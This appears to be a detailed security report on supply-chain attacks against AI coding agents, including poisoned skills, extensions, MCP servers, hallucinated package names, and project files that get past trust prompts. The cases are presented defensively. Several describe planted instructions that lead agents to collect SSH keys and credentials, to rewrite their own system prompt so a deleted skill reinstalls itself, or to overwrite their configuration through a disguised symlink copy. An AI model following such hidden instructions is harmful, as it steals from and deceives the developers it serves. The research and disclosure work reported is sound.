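Liu and colleagues compared each skill's documentation with what the skill did when it ran. In 115 of the 157 skills, they found capabilities that a reader could not have inferred from the documentation. Of these hidden capabilities, 47.2% were undocumented network addresses and 18.4% were conditions that had to be met before the harmful part ran. Only 15 skills disguised their code by encoding it.

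Most attackers gave the skill a dull name and left the harmful part out of the description. A skill called math-calculator opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. One skill for making presentations was a copy of a legitimate one with 98.3% of the text unchanged. The attacker added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Someone skimming the file would probably see nothing odd, since making a backup before editing a document is sensible.

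Six skills used the agent's own features to attack the user. One redirected all requests meant for Anthropic's Claude models to the attacker's server and a different model, so the attacker could read every prompt and piece of code sent. Another used hooks to monitor each tool call and send the results elsewhere. Two stayed inactive until they received a particular codeword.

The study also reports that hidden features rise from 0% of basic skills to 100% of advanced ones, and takes this as evidence that better attackers hide more. But both figures follow from the researchers' definitions, which class a skill as basic if it has no hidden features and advanced if it has them. The finding that 73.2% of all the malicious skills had hidden features does not depend on these definitions, and it supports the researchers' advice to compare documentation with behaviour.

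#### A fake extension and a large theft

Editor extensions can do the same kind of damage with no agent involved. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, the security company Kaspersky investigated a 2025 case in which a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing an extension in the Cursor editor. The extension was supposed to support Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs. It copied the description and logo of a real extension but had none of its functions.

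The extension fetched a chain of scripts that ended in two malicious programs. One gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and the other collected data from browsers, email programs and cryptocurrency wallets. The victim reported using only free online services to detect malware.

The fake extension came from Open VSX, an open-source registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. Microsoft's terms of use allow only Microsoft products to use its extension store, so Cursor and similar editors rely on Open VSX instead.

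### Clean at first, changed later

Attackers can keep an add-on harmless until people have installed it. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes one such campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found the campaign. The attackers copied real skills and published them under slightly different names, a technique called typosquatting. The copies stayed harmless while they collected installs.

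Later, the attackers added instructions for agents to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database logins and access tokens, and send them with details of the machine to an outside server. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs.

Zenity stresses that this is a total of downloads, not victims. One person may install a skill several times or on several machines. Many of the installs date from the period when the skills were harmless. An installed skill is normally a copy of files, so those users would be at risk only if their copy later updated. The figure does show how widely the attackers had spread their names before the change.

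Some of the skills were also designed to survive removal. One contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another silently replaced Claude's built-in skill for creating new skills with an imitation. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages with reserved names, which it thinks the attackers were keeping for later use. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and the repositories behind them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but this did not remove copies already on people's machines or in other projects.

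Attackers have also used this method with MCP servers. In September 2025, security researchers found that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email through the Postmark service, had begun adding a hidden recipient to every message after a series of clean versions. A developer who reviewed the code of an early version would have found nothing wrong.

In both cases, the attacker published a clean version first and could then release a malicious one without breaking into anything, because publishers can update their own add-ons. The marketplace treated the malicious version as an ordinary update.

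### Taken over from the maintainer

An attacker can reach an established add-on's users by stealing its developer's publishing token. Developers keep these tokens on workstations and in automated build systems, and sometimes accidentally copy them into public code.

*Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025) describes a leak of tokens used to publish extensions. The security company Wiz had found such tokens in public repositories, and some belonged to accounts on the Open VSX registry. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, confirmed that a small number had leaked and that an attacker could use them to publish or modify extensions.

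An upload made with a stolen token looks like the owner's, both to the registry and to developers, who see the add-on's real name, history and install count. This makes token theft more dangerous than a look-alike add-on, which requires the victim to choose the wrong entry.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent, to the npm package registry. The release had an added installation step that put a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. OpenClaw is not itself malicious, which limited the practical harm, but whoever held the token could have added any program.

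As in the attacks by UNC6780, one theft can lead to the next if a compromised package runs on another maintainer's machine and exposes that person's tokens.

### Swapped in the distribution channel

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace delivered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which connects the editor to the agent. Anthropic had not published the tampered file, and nobody had stolen its publishing account. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malicious version was available for about 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. The notice first listed version 2.1.313, and Cursor later added 2.1.312 (Mynavi News, 2026).

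#### What the extension collected

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports an analysis by Phorion, the macOS security firm that found the poisoned extension. The attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file and left the rest intact, so it still looked like the genuine Claude Code extension. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the extension's normal start-up routine.

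It sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the operating system, the home and working folders, the Git email address and the public IP address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. Calum Hall, Phorion's chief executive, says the attacker can learn from the names alone which machines hold cloud credentials and which to go after first.

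The values were probably meant to come later, by hand. The code added the attacker's SSH key to the keys authorized to log in to the developer's account. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could reach the machine, and retried about every 60 seconds. Startup entries restored the connection after a reboot, even if the developer had removed the extension.

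#### Why remote access mostly failed

The attacker's key works only if the machine accepts SSH logins, and many workstations have them turned off. The code tried to turn them on, but that normally requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines.

Coding errors made the attack more likely to fail. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* (2026) explains that on a Mac, the malicious code lacked administrator rights when it checked whether remote login was off, so it got an error and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. On Windows, it tried to run its setup through a Unix command shell, which a standard Windows installation does not have.

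Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to machines where remote login stayed off. Hall warned against reading too much into this. On a Mac where remote login was already on, or where the user turned it on later, the attacker's key would have worked while the machine was connected to the attacker's server. Cursor had the hosting company take that server offline, which cut the connection and stopped the reports.

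The number of victims is also uncertain. CNA reported on 30 October that the incident had affected up to 5,000 users, following Cursor's first wording. Cursor later described this figure as the maximum number of users who could have received the tampered files, because they had requested certain versions of the extension that day. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) notes that this is a count of possible deliveries, not confirmed infections.

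#### How the file got into the marketplace

At first, nobody outside Cursor could tell how the attacker had published under Anthropic's name. Cursor explained it on 13 November, in a report that Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique summarise. The attack went through several systems, and each gave the attacker the means to enter the next:

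1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a supplier it used to train and run models. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker obtained it.
2. The key gave read access to a storage area that the two companies shared. The attacker copied records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
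3. With credentials from those records, the attacker entered several online services that Cursor used internally, and reached archived code, support data and email.
4. Another stolen credential, found in data from an internal system, gave access to the marketplace's cache, a store of copies from which Cursor delivers extensions. The attacker placed the tampered files there.

In the company's own account, the first failure was a supplier's. The records that Cursor kept and shared were just as important, because secrets left in them helped an attacker reach the system that delivers code to other developers. Radar Digital adds that on 1 November, three days after removing the extension, Cursor blocked the last activity it attributes to the attacker.

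The cache explains why Help Net Security first reported, mistakenly, that Phorion had found the malicious version on Open VSX, which supplies the extensions in Cursor's marketplace. In an update to the article, Ax Sharma, who leads research at Manifold Security, rejects claims that the copy on Open VSX had been tampered with too. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor has since said the attack did not affect Open VSX or Anthropic's genuine extension. Microsoft said that neither its own extension store nor the Claude Code package on npm had carried the malicious files, and that Anthropic had confirmed its own systems were not compromised.

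The original extension on Open VSX stayed clean while Cursor delivered a different file under the same name, so anyone who inspected the original that morning would have found nothing malicious.

### Install counts, verified publishers and automatic updates

Install counts can mislead developers, who tend to rely on such signs when they cannot read the code of everything they install. A high count suggests that many people have used an add-on without trouble, but the fake Solidity extension had 54,000 downloads against 61,000 for the real one, a difference too small to raise suspicion. A search for "solidity" on Open VSX listed the fake fourth and the real one eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently. After the fake was removed, a new one appeared with 2 million downloads, more than thirty times as many as the real extension.

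The attackers on skills.sh did have many installs, but they got them with a harmless version. Even an accurate install count is weak evidence about the current version, because most users counted installed an earlier one.

A publisher's name is better evidence, but only of who owns the listing. Checking it carefully helps users spot crude look-alikes, but this can be hard. The second fake Solidity extension copied the real developer's name with a capital I in place of a lowercase L, and the two letters look the same in Cursor's font. In the two skill registries, brand names offered no protection against the publisher that impersonated 85 brands.

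An early Russian report, *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), noted that the package in the October attack appeared under Anthropic's verified account. The verification was genuine, but it did not cover the file that the cache delivered. Sharma told Help Net Security that "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." He thinks security software should have noticed within seconds that the extension was adding SSH keys, which a coding extension has no good reason to do. The editor could also compare the file it receives with the one the publisher released, as long as the reference copy or signature comes from somewhere the attacker does not control.

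Automatic updates are harder to judge because they also deliver security fixes. In October, they could bring the tampered extension to developers who had installed Claude Code long before. An editor set to hold back new releases for one day would have skipped the malicious version, because Cursor removed it after about 11 hours.

The same delay helps much less when nobody notices the problem quickly. Liu and colleagues report that malicious skills went undetected in the registries for three months. A one-day wait would not have protected anyone who installed them, and waiting a day to install a genuine security fix would have left the developer exposed for that extra day.

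## Malicious packages that agents choose and install

Developers usually pick their own add-ons, but many leave the choice of packages to the coding agent. An agent asked to read a spreadsheet can install a package that the developer has never heard of. Attackers can exploit this by registering package names that models tend to make up, or by writing documentation that makes models more likely to choose their package. Some malicious packages also use a coding agent already on the machine.

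### From a package name to running code

Adding a package usually takes five steps:

1. The model writes a package name, either in an install command or in the project's list of dependencies (the packages it needs).
2. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, looks up the name in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. It picks a version that fits the project's requirements, often the newest.
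3. It reads that package's own list of dependencies and looks those up too, then the dependencies of the dependencies.
4. It downloads everything and may run the packages' install scripts.
5. The rest of a package's code runs when a program imports the package.

A developer who approves an install command sees the package named in it, but the package manager may download dozens of others. A package's presence in the registry is also little evidence that it is safe, because anyone with an email address can publish on npm and PyPI, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

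Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for a particular machine, but attackers use them too. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes a worm (a program that copies itself) that infected 170 npm packages and ran from an install script. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen, spreads across npm, RubyGems, and PyPI* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 one infected release had three separate triggers that started its malware on install.

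Developers can block install scripts, wait before accepting new releases, or install only from a private registry. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code that runs when the package is imported. A coding agent may trigger that code quickly, because it often runs the project's tests soon after installing a package.

### Package names that models make up

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many coding questions, collects the made-up package names and publishes malware under them. The attacker does not need to contact the victim, who only has to ask a similar question later. The attack is also cheap, since Churilov spent an estimated $1,160 querying five models.

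The best-known measurement of made-up package names comes from Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025), who had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, and the models made up 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced a made-up name, 43% of the names came back in every repeat, which matters because a name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again.

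The 19.7% figure is now mostly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the open-source ones raised the average, with a rate of 21.7% compared with 5.2% for commercial models.

In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked the package names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also corrected an error in earlier versions of his paper, which had counted many valid Python imports as made up because the module's name differed from its package's name. This and smaller fixes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

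| Model | Share of package mentions that were made up | Share of answers with at least one made-up package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini did worst on the first measure and best on the second because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code contains no package names.

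The best of the five has nearly the same rate as GPT-4 Turbo, which was the best model in the earlier study at 3.59%. Open models seem to have improved a lot, but Churilov tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2, which is much stronger than the average open model. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

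#### How often attackers register the names

All five models made up the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four AI companies. About half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package. The registries' rules block registration of some of the names. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 53 of the 127 names on an earlier list.

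Churilov also measured how often someone registered a made-up name. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1%) were on a registry about six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. He did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from doing so.

His list of the names shared by all five models was accidentally public from April to November 2026, which let him compare published names with unpublished ones. Only one of the 104 names on the list was registered as a package in that time, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But the groups were small, so the study could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

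Based on these figures, if the registered names come up as often as the other made-up names, roughly one in 1,800 to one in 2,500 package mentions would point to a made-up name that somebody had recently registered. Only a fraction of those would be malicious. The estimate leaves out names that attackers had registered before the test, because Churilov's method counts any package that already existed as real. He did find at least 23 names among the models' suggestions that had hosted malware in the past.

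Churilov tested plain models, which answer once and stop. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another, so a made-up name often wastes only one step. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) makes the same point about tools that check whether a name exists. Asking the model to check its own recommendation can help, but the model may repeat the error.

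### A made-up name in 237 repositories

People and agents also copy made-up names from one another. The security company Aikido describes a test by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. The real tool has a different install command. He published an empty package under the made-up name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

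In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found a similar case that had spread through skills. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a JavaScript package called react-codeshift that nobody had published. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By the time Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from doing so, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run the package.

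He traced all of them to a single upload in October 2025, which had added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills told the agent to run react-codeshift. About 100 of the 237 were direct copies of the repository. One user had put the file into more than 30 of their own projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

The command in the skills uses npx, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. An agent that follows one of these skills therefore runs whatever code is published under the package's name at that moment.

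Eriksen's download figures are the best evidence that anyone used these instructions. A new npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from automatic scanners and copying services, and then none. His got about 74 on the first day and 12 over the next five days. He concludes that the 12 came from agents carrying out the skills. Some of them probably did, but download counts do not show whether an agent or a person ran the command. The count of 237 repositories also overstates the reach of the error, since none of them was a major project.

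An attacker can also cause this kind of error. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes "dependency steering", in which a malicious skill leads an agent to recommend a package the attacker has chosen. The skill itself does not have to contain harmful code, because the harm comes from the package.

### Documentation written to persuade a model

A coding agent that searches for a package has to judge it largely by its name, description and documentation, all of which the publisher writes. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that seems to exploit this. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls the malware PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the company counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages, most of them aimed at cryptocurrency developers.

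The attackers used two layers of packages. The first layer was bait. Its packages offered working cryptocurrency functions, came with documentation that praised them and contained no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies, most of them popular and genuine, but a few belonged to the second layer, which stole passwords and wallet keys while posing as routine tools for checking data.

This arrangement let the attackers keep a bait package's reputation when defenders caught the malware behind it. On 7 October 2025, npm removed one of the second-layer packages. The same day, the attackers published the identical code under a new name, then updated the bait package to point to it. An agent that inspected only the bait would have found nothing harmful in either version.

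The attackers also changed the form of the malicious code, which began as short scripts that an agent could have read. In February 2026 the attackers packed the script into an executable file, and the package grew from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes. Later versions used compiled code, which was smaller. Pezo thinks the aim was to keep the code out of files that models can easily read, though the change would also help the code evade ordinary scanners.

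#### How strong the evidence is that agents fell for it

Pezo found two cases in which an AI system seems to have used the bait. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, wrote that one of the packages had a function it needed, though the attackers could have written the post themselves. In February, the developers of a cryptocurrency trading program added the same bait package in a commit (a recorded change to the code) that lists Claude Opus as co-author. The bait brought in the malicious package, which could steal the keys to users' wallets.

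The commit is good evidence that an agent helped add the package, but it does not show that the model chose the package, because a person could have asked for it by name.

Pezo goes further, writing that the group's packages have been more successful at tricking coding agents than humans, but he gives no count of either. Rizzo's *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network* places PromptMink in a wider campaign that put over 50 malicious packages into more than 100 GitHub repositories and promoted them on social media. The promotion suggests that the attackers still wanted human victims.

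Pezo's best argument is that criminals can test an attack on a coding agent before using it. They can run the same agent themselves, see whether it picks the malicious package, and rewrite the documentation until it does. A criminal who writes to a person usually gets one attempt and cannot rehearse it.

### Malware that gave orders to installed agents

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the Nx team's own account. The attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub, stole the token for publishing on npm, and used it to release the packages. They stayed available for about four hours. (Attackers hit the project again in May 2026, when, according to Hsu, in *Postmortem*, someone published a malicious version of its editor extension, Nx Console.)

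Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) analysed the malware for Socket in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. An install script collected GitHub and npm tokens and the contents of environment variables. It then looked for three command-line agents, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission prompts switched off and asked the agent to write a list of files that might be of interest.

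The script, rather than the agent, then read the listed files and uploaded them, with everything else it had collected, to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Because of this split, the request to the model did not mention theft.

Several companies examined the stolen data, which the attacker had left in public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes where the agent step failed. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Some of those agents had no working login or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini CLI's default limits on which folders it may read stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched only the Nx package's folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

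Wiz concludes that the agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian (2025), which searches public code for leaked secrets, reached a similar result using a different method. Of 366 systems where the malware called on an agent, 95 produced the list of files. The two companies disagree on how common the agents were, and GitGuardian found them on 33% of the affected systems. GitGuardian also puts more weight on refusals, but Wiz's breakdown shows that other failures were at least as important.

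The agents contributed little to the damage. The files they listed, more than 20,000 in Wiz's sample, contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the whole attack leaked over 2,000. The part of the script that did not use agents stole most of these. In a second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, which also required no agent.

The attacker also refined the request to the agents during those four hours, and Wiz found three versions. One claimed that the search was an authorised security test, wording that Wiz links to refusals. A later version dropped the claim and described the model as a file-search agent. Since 2025, models have become better at refusing some attacks, but agents have also become more capable, so the figures from Nx are a poor guide to how well a similar attack would work now.

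### Packages that change what the agent reads

Malware can also change a machine in ways that affect the agent's later sessions. In February 2026, Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) traces to 19 npm packages under two publisher names. The packages had names resembling those of popular packages, such as claude-code (Raj, *SANDWORM_MODE*, 2026). Besides stealing credentials and spreading itself, the worm installed a malicious MCP server and added it to the settings of AI coding tools.

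According to CyberInsider, the targets included Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. The server offered tools with ordinary names, such as one for indexing a project. Hidden instructions in the tools directed the model to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens without informing the user. This is the tool poisoning that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, except that the malware connected the server without the developer choosing it.

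The worm could already read the same files without the server, so one likely reason for adding it is persistence. A developer who deletes the package may leave the server in the agent's settings, where it can steal credentials created after the infection. Security software may also be less likely to flag a coding agent that reads files than an unknown program that does the same. Both advantages depend on the model following the hidden text.

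CrowdStrike presents SANDWORM_MODE as a new class of attack. Raj notes that earlier malware already stole credentials and copied itself, so what is new is the MCP server and the focus on AI tools. SC Media reports that Socket could not tell whether SANDWORM_MODE came from the people behind an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, or from a copycat.

TrapDoor, a campaign that Socket identified in May 2026, used instruction files instead of a server. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* counts 34 malicious packages and 384 versions on npm, PyPI and Crates.io (the Rust registry). The campaign began on 19 May, three days earlier than first reported. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the packages posed as developer tools and security scanners.

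The npm packages placed CLAUDE.md files and their Cursor equivalents on the victim's machine. These files contained instructions for the agent to search for secrets, presented as a security scan. The instructions were written in zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, so a person who opened the file would not see them.

It is unclear how well this worked. VPN Central's *TrapDoor Campaign Uses Malicious npm, PyPI, and Crates.io Packages* says the trick may not work consistently in all tools, and Shaikh and Montaruli's 209 attempts with invisible characters all failed. But their test put the characters in tool descriptions, and an agent may be more likely to follow an instruction file. As with Nx, TrapDoor's ordinary code stole credentials whether or not the agent followed the instructions.

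### How much agents add to an older problem

Malicious packages did serious damage before attackers began targeting agents. Krebs on Security (2025) describes how the Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for an npm token and used it to infect the 20 most popular packages that the token could change. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) reports that more than 500 packages were compromised in three incidents that year. Victims of these attacks often already use the package, so it makes little difference whether a person or an agent first chose it.

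People also try to install packages that do not exist. In another article, *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, and getting an error because nobody had published the package it named. He writes that if an attacker had registered the name, he would have approved the installation without a second thought. His example involves neither an AI-generated name nor an agent.

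Much of the evidence about agents comes from companies that sell protection against malicious packages. ReversingLabs ends its PromptMink report by recommending its own add-ons for coding agents, and Aikido and Socket sell scanners. This is little reason to doubt the incidents, since competitors have independently examined PromptMink, Nx, SANDWORM_MODE and TrapDoor. There is more reason for caution about claims that agents are easier to fool than people, because the companies had no comparable group of people to measure against.

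Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily by giving the same programming tasks to developers with and without an agent, placing bait packages in a private copy of the registry, and counting how often each group installed one. The result would probably depend on the model and on how closely the developers read its work. Even if agents chose as carefully as people do, they could raise the total risk by adding more packages in the same time.

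## Project files that configure the agent

TrapDoor's packages had to run on a developer's machine before they could leave instruction files there. An attacker can skip that step by putting an instruction file, a hook or a list of MCP servers in a project and persuading a developer to open it.

Teams keep such files with the source code so that a developer who clones a shared project gets the same agent settings as the rest of the team, as Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out in *Caught in the Hook*, a report for the security company Check Point. Anyone who can commit to the repository can also change those settings for everybody. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that reviewers rarely check configuration as closely as code because they think of it as metadata.

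Criminals already use project files this way. In a campaign known as Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and the VS Code editor ran a task stored in it. Google Cloud describes a similar task file, hidden in the Cursor settings of a supposed coding challenge, that fetched code from the internet and ran it in memory. Security engines did not detect the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service.

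### What the trust prompt covers

Coding agents handle this risk by asking the developer to trust a folder before they work in it. Current versions of Claude Code and Codex follow roughly this order:

1. The program checks whether the developer has already trusted the folder.
2. If not, it shows the trust prompt and waits.
3. After a yes, it applies the project's settings, starts the project's MCP servers and runs any hooks set for the start of a session.
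4. The developer types a request. The model, which now has the instruction files in its context, begins to act, and permission rules apply to its tool calls.
5. The next time the developer opens the folder, the program skips the prompt.

Code from the project can therefore run at the third step, before the model has produced anything or the developer has approved any command. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) recommends treating trust in a project "like running its setup script".

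Codex adds a second check for hooks. From version 0.129.0 onward, it stores a hash of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition, so any change to it requires a new review. The hash does not cover the script that a hook calls, so an attacker could rewrite the script without triggering a new review.

Datadog's researchers then looked for ways to run code at startup without a hook. In Codex, they listed a local MCP server in the project's configuration. Codex started it as soon as they trusted the folder, with no second review, and the model never had to call any of its tools.

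The researchers used a project's environment settings to make Claude Code run a file from the repository. Claude Code runs Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, at startup to learn about the project. A program that runs Git by name alone gets the first match in a list of folders called the search path. The researchers changed the search path so that their file came first. The file then passed the request on to the real Git, so the session looked normal. Other settings can have a similar effect on Python or Node.js. Datadog warns that no list of dangerous settings will be complete, because any program can give a setting its own meaning.

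Reusing an earlier trust decision creates its own risks. According to Rapid7, Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used a Git file inside the project to check whether the developer had already trusted the project. A malicious repository could point that file at a folder the developer had trusted, and Claude Code would skip the trust prompt and run the repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

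### What ran before the developer answered

Donenfeld and Vanunu found three flaws in Claude Code in 2025. In the first, the prompt did not explain what the developer was agreeing to. In the other two, Claude Code acted before the developer had answered. Two of the three are best known by their CVE numbers.

| Flaw | What a malicious project could do | The missing check | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
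| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | Run hooks at session start, after a yes | The prompt did not say that a yes let files run without further confirmation | 1.0.87 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start its own MCP servers before any answer | Server start-up did not wait for the user's approval | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's API key to the attacker before any answer | Network requests did not wait for the user's answer | 2.0.65 |

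Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline connects CVE-2025-59536 to the MCP servers, not the hooks. The number is easy to assign to the hooks flaw because their report's title names two CVE numbers for three flaws. The vendor's text, reprinted in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), fits the timeline because it describes code that ran before the user accepted the prompt, whereas the hooks ran only after the user accepted.

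#### Hooks

The researchers added a hook that opened the calculator, then started Claude Code and accepted its prompt. The calculator opened at once. They had expected a second prompt before the hook ran, because they had read in the first one that Claude Code might run files "with your permission", and it asked before running ordinary shell commands.

Anthropic's fix was a clearer warning, and hooks still ran if the user chose "Yes, proceed." Anthropic acknowledged in its advisory, in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), that users may not have understood what that option allowed. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected.

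#### MCP servers

The new warning mentioned MCP servers, so the researchers looked for a way around it. They found two settings, meant for teams that share tools, that approve a project's servers automatically. The project's own settings file could turn them on, so a malicious project could both list a server and approve it. In the researchers' test, the server's command ran while the trust prompt was still on the screen. The official record, maintained by MITRE (2025), lists the flaw in versions before 1.0.111. Anthropic's fix makes servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

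#### The API key

CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a user's API key without running malicious code on the user's machine. Claude Code sends its requests to the address in a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which companies can change to route requests through their own gateway. Project files could also change this setting, so a malicious project could redirect the requests to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the user's API key, before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project.

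NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, lists version 2.0.65 as the fix and includes a severity score of 5.3 out of 10 from GitHub. That score seems low for some victims, because an API key can belong to a workspace, a storage area that a team shares, and the researchers used one key to read files uploaded with another. The service does not allow direct downloads of uploaded files, so they asked Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

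Anthropic made Claude Code hold back all requests until the user accepts the prompt. The setting remains, however, and Backslash Security (2026) found in August that Claude Code still sends the user's sign-in token to whatever address the setting contains, without a warning. A malicious project can therefore still obtain the token of any user who accepts the prompt.

#### Helpful work done too early

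Other researchers found the same kind of mistake in routine start-up tasks:

- Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a Git configuration that names a program for checking signatures on commits. Older versions of Claude Code triggered that program before the trust prompt. Cloning does not copy this configuration, so the attacker would have to send the project another way, such as in an archive.
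- GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) covers a start-up check of the version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. Yarn loaded the project's plugins in order to answer.
- In a third flaw, described by GitLab, Claude Code read the project's permission mode before it decided whether to show the prompt. A project that asked for the most permissive mode made the prompt disappear.

Anthropic has fixed these flaws one at a time. A general rule would bar the program from using anything in a project, even to check a version number, until the developer answers. This is difficult because tools like Git and Yarn read project files on their own.

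### SymJack: an approved copy with a different destination

Inspecting a project before opening it helps only if the dangerous settings are already in it. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (26 May 2026) describes an attack in which the project's configuration files are empty when the developer downloads them.

The attack relies on a symbolic link, a file system entry that stands for another file. If a program writes to the link, the operating system writes to the target. The malicious project contains such a link, named like a video in a documentation folder, and its target is the agent's own configuration. The attack then goes as follows:

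1. The developer trusts the folder and sends any message.
2. The project's instruction file, posing as a guide to generating documentation, tells the agent to copy a video into the documentation folder.
3. The agent asks to run the copy command, and the developer approves it.
4. The "video" is really a block of settings. The operating system follows the link and writes those settings into the agent's configuration.
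5. At the next restart, the agent starts the MCP server that the new settings name, and the attacker's code runs with the developer's access rights.

The agents' file-editing tools check for sensitive paths, but a shell command bypasses those checks. The permission prompt shows the command's text, which mentions only a video and a folder, so the developer cannot see that the copy changes the agent's settings.

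Adversa AI made the attack work in six agents. By late May, the vendors had responded as follows:

| Product | Vendor's reply | What the approval prompt showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Rejected as out of scope | Real destination in some cases, since version 2.1.129 |
| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Declined | The link, with no warning |
| Cursor CLI | Declined as a duplicate | The link, with no warning |
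| GitHub Copilot CLI | None yet | A warning for some links outside the project, without the real target |
| Grok Build | None yet | The link, with no warning |
| Codex CLI | Declined | The link, with no warning |

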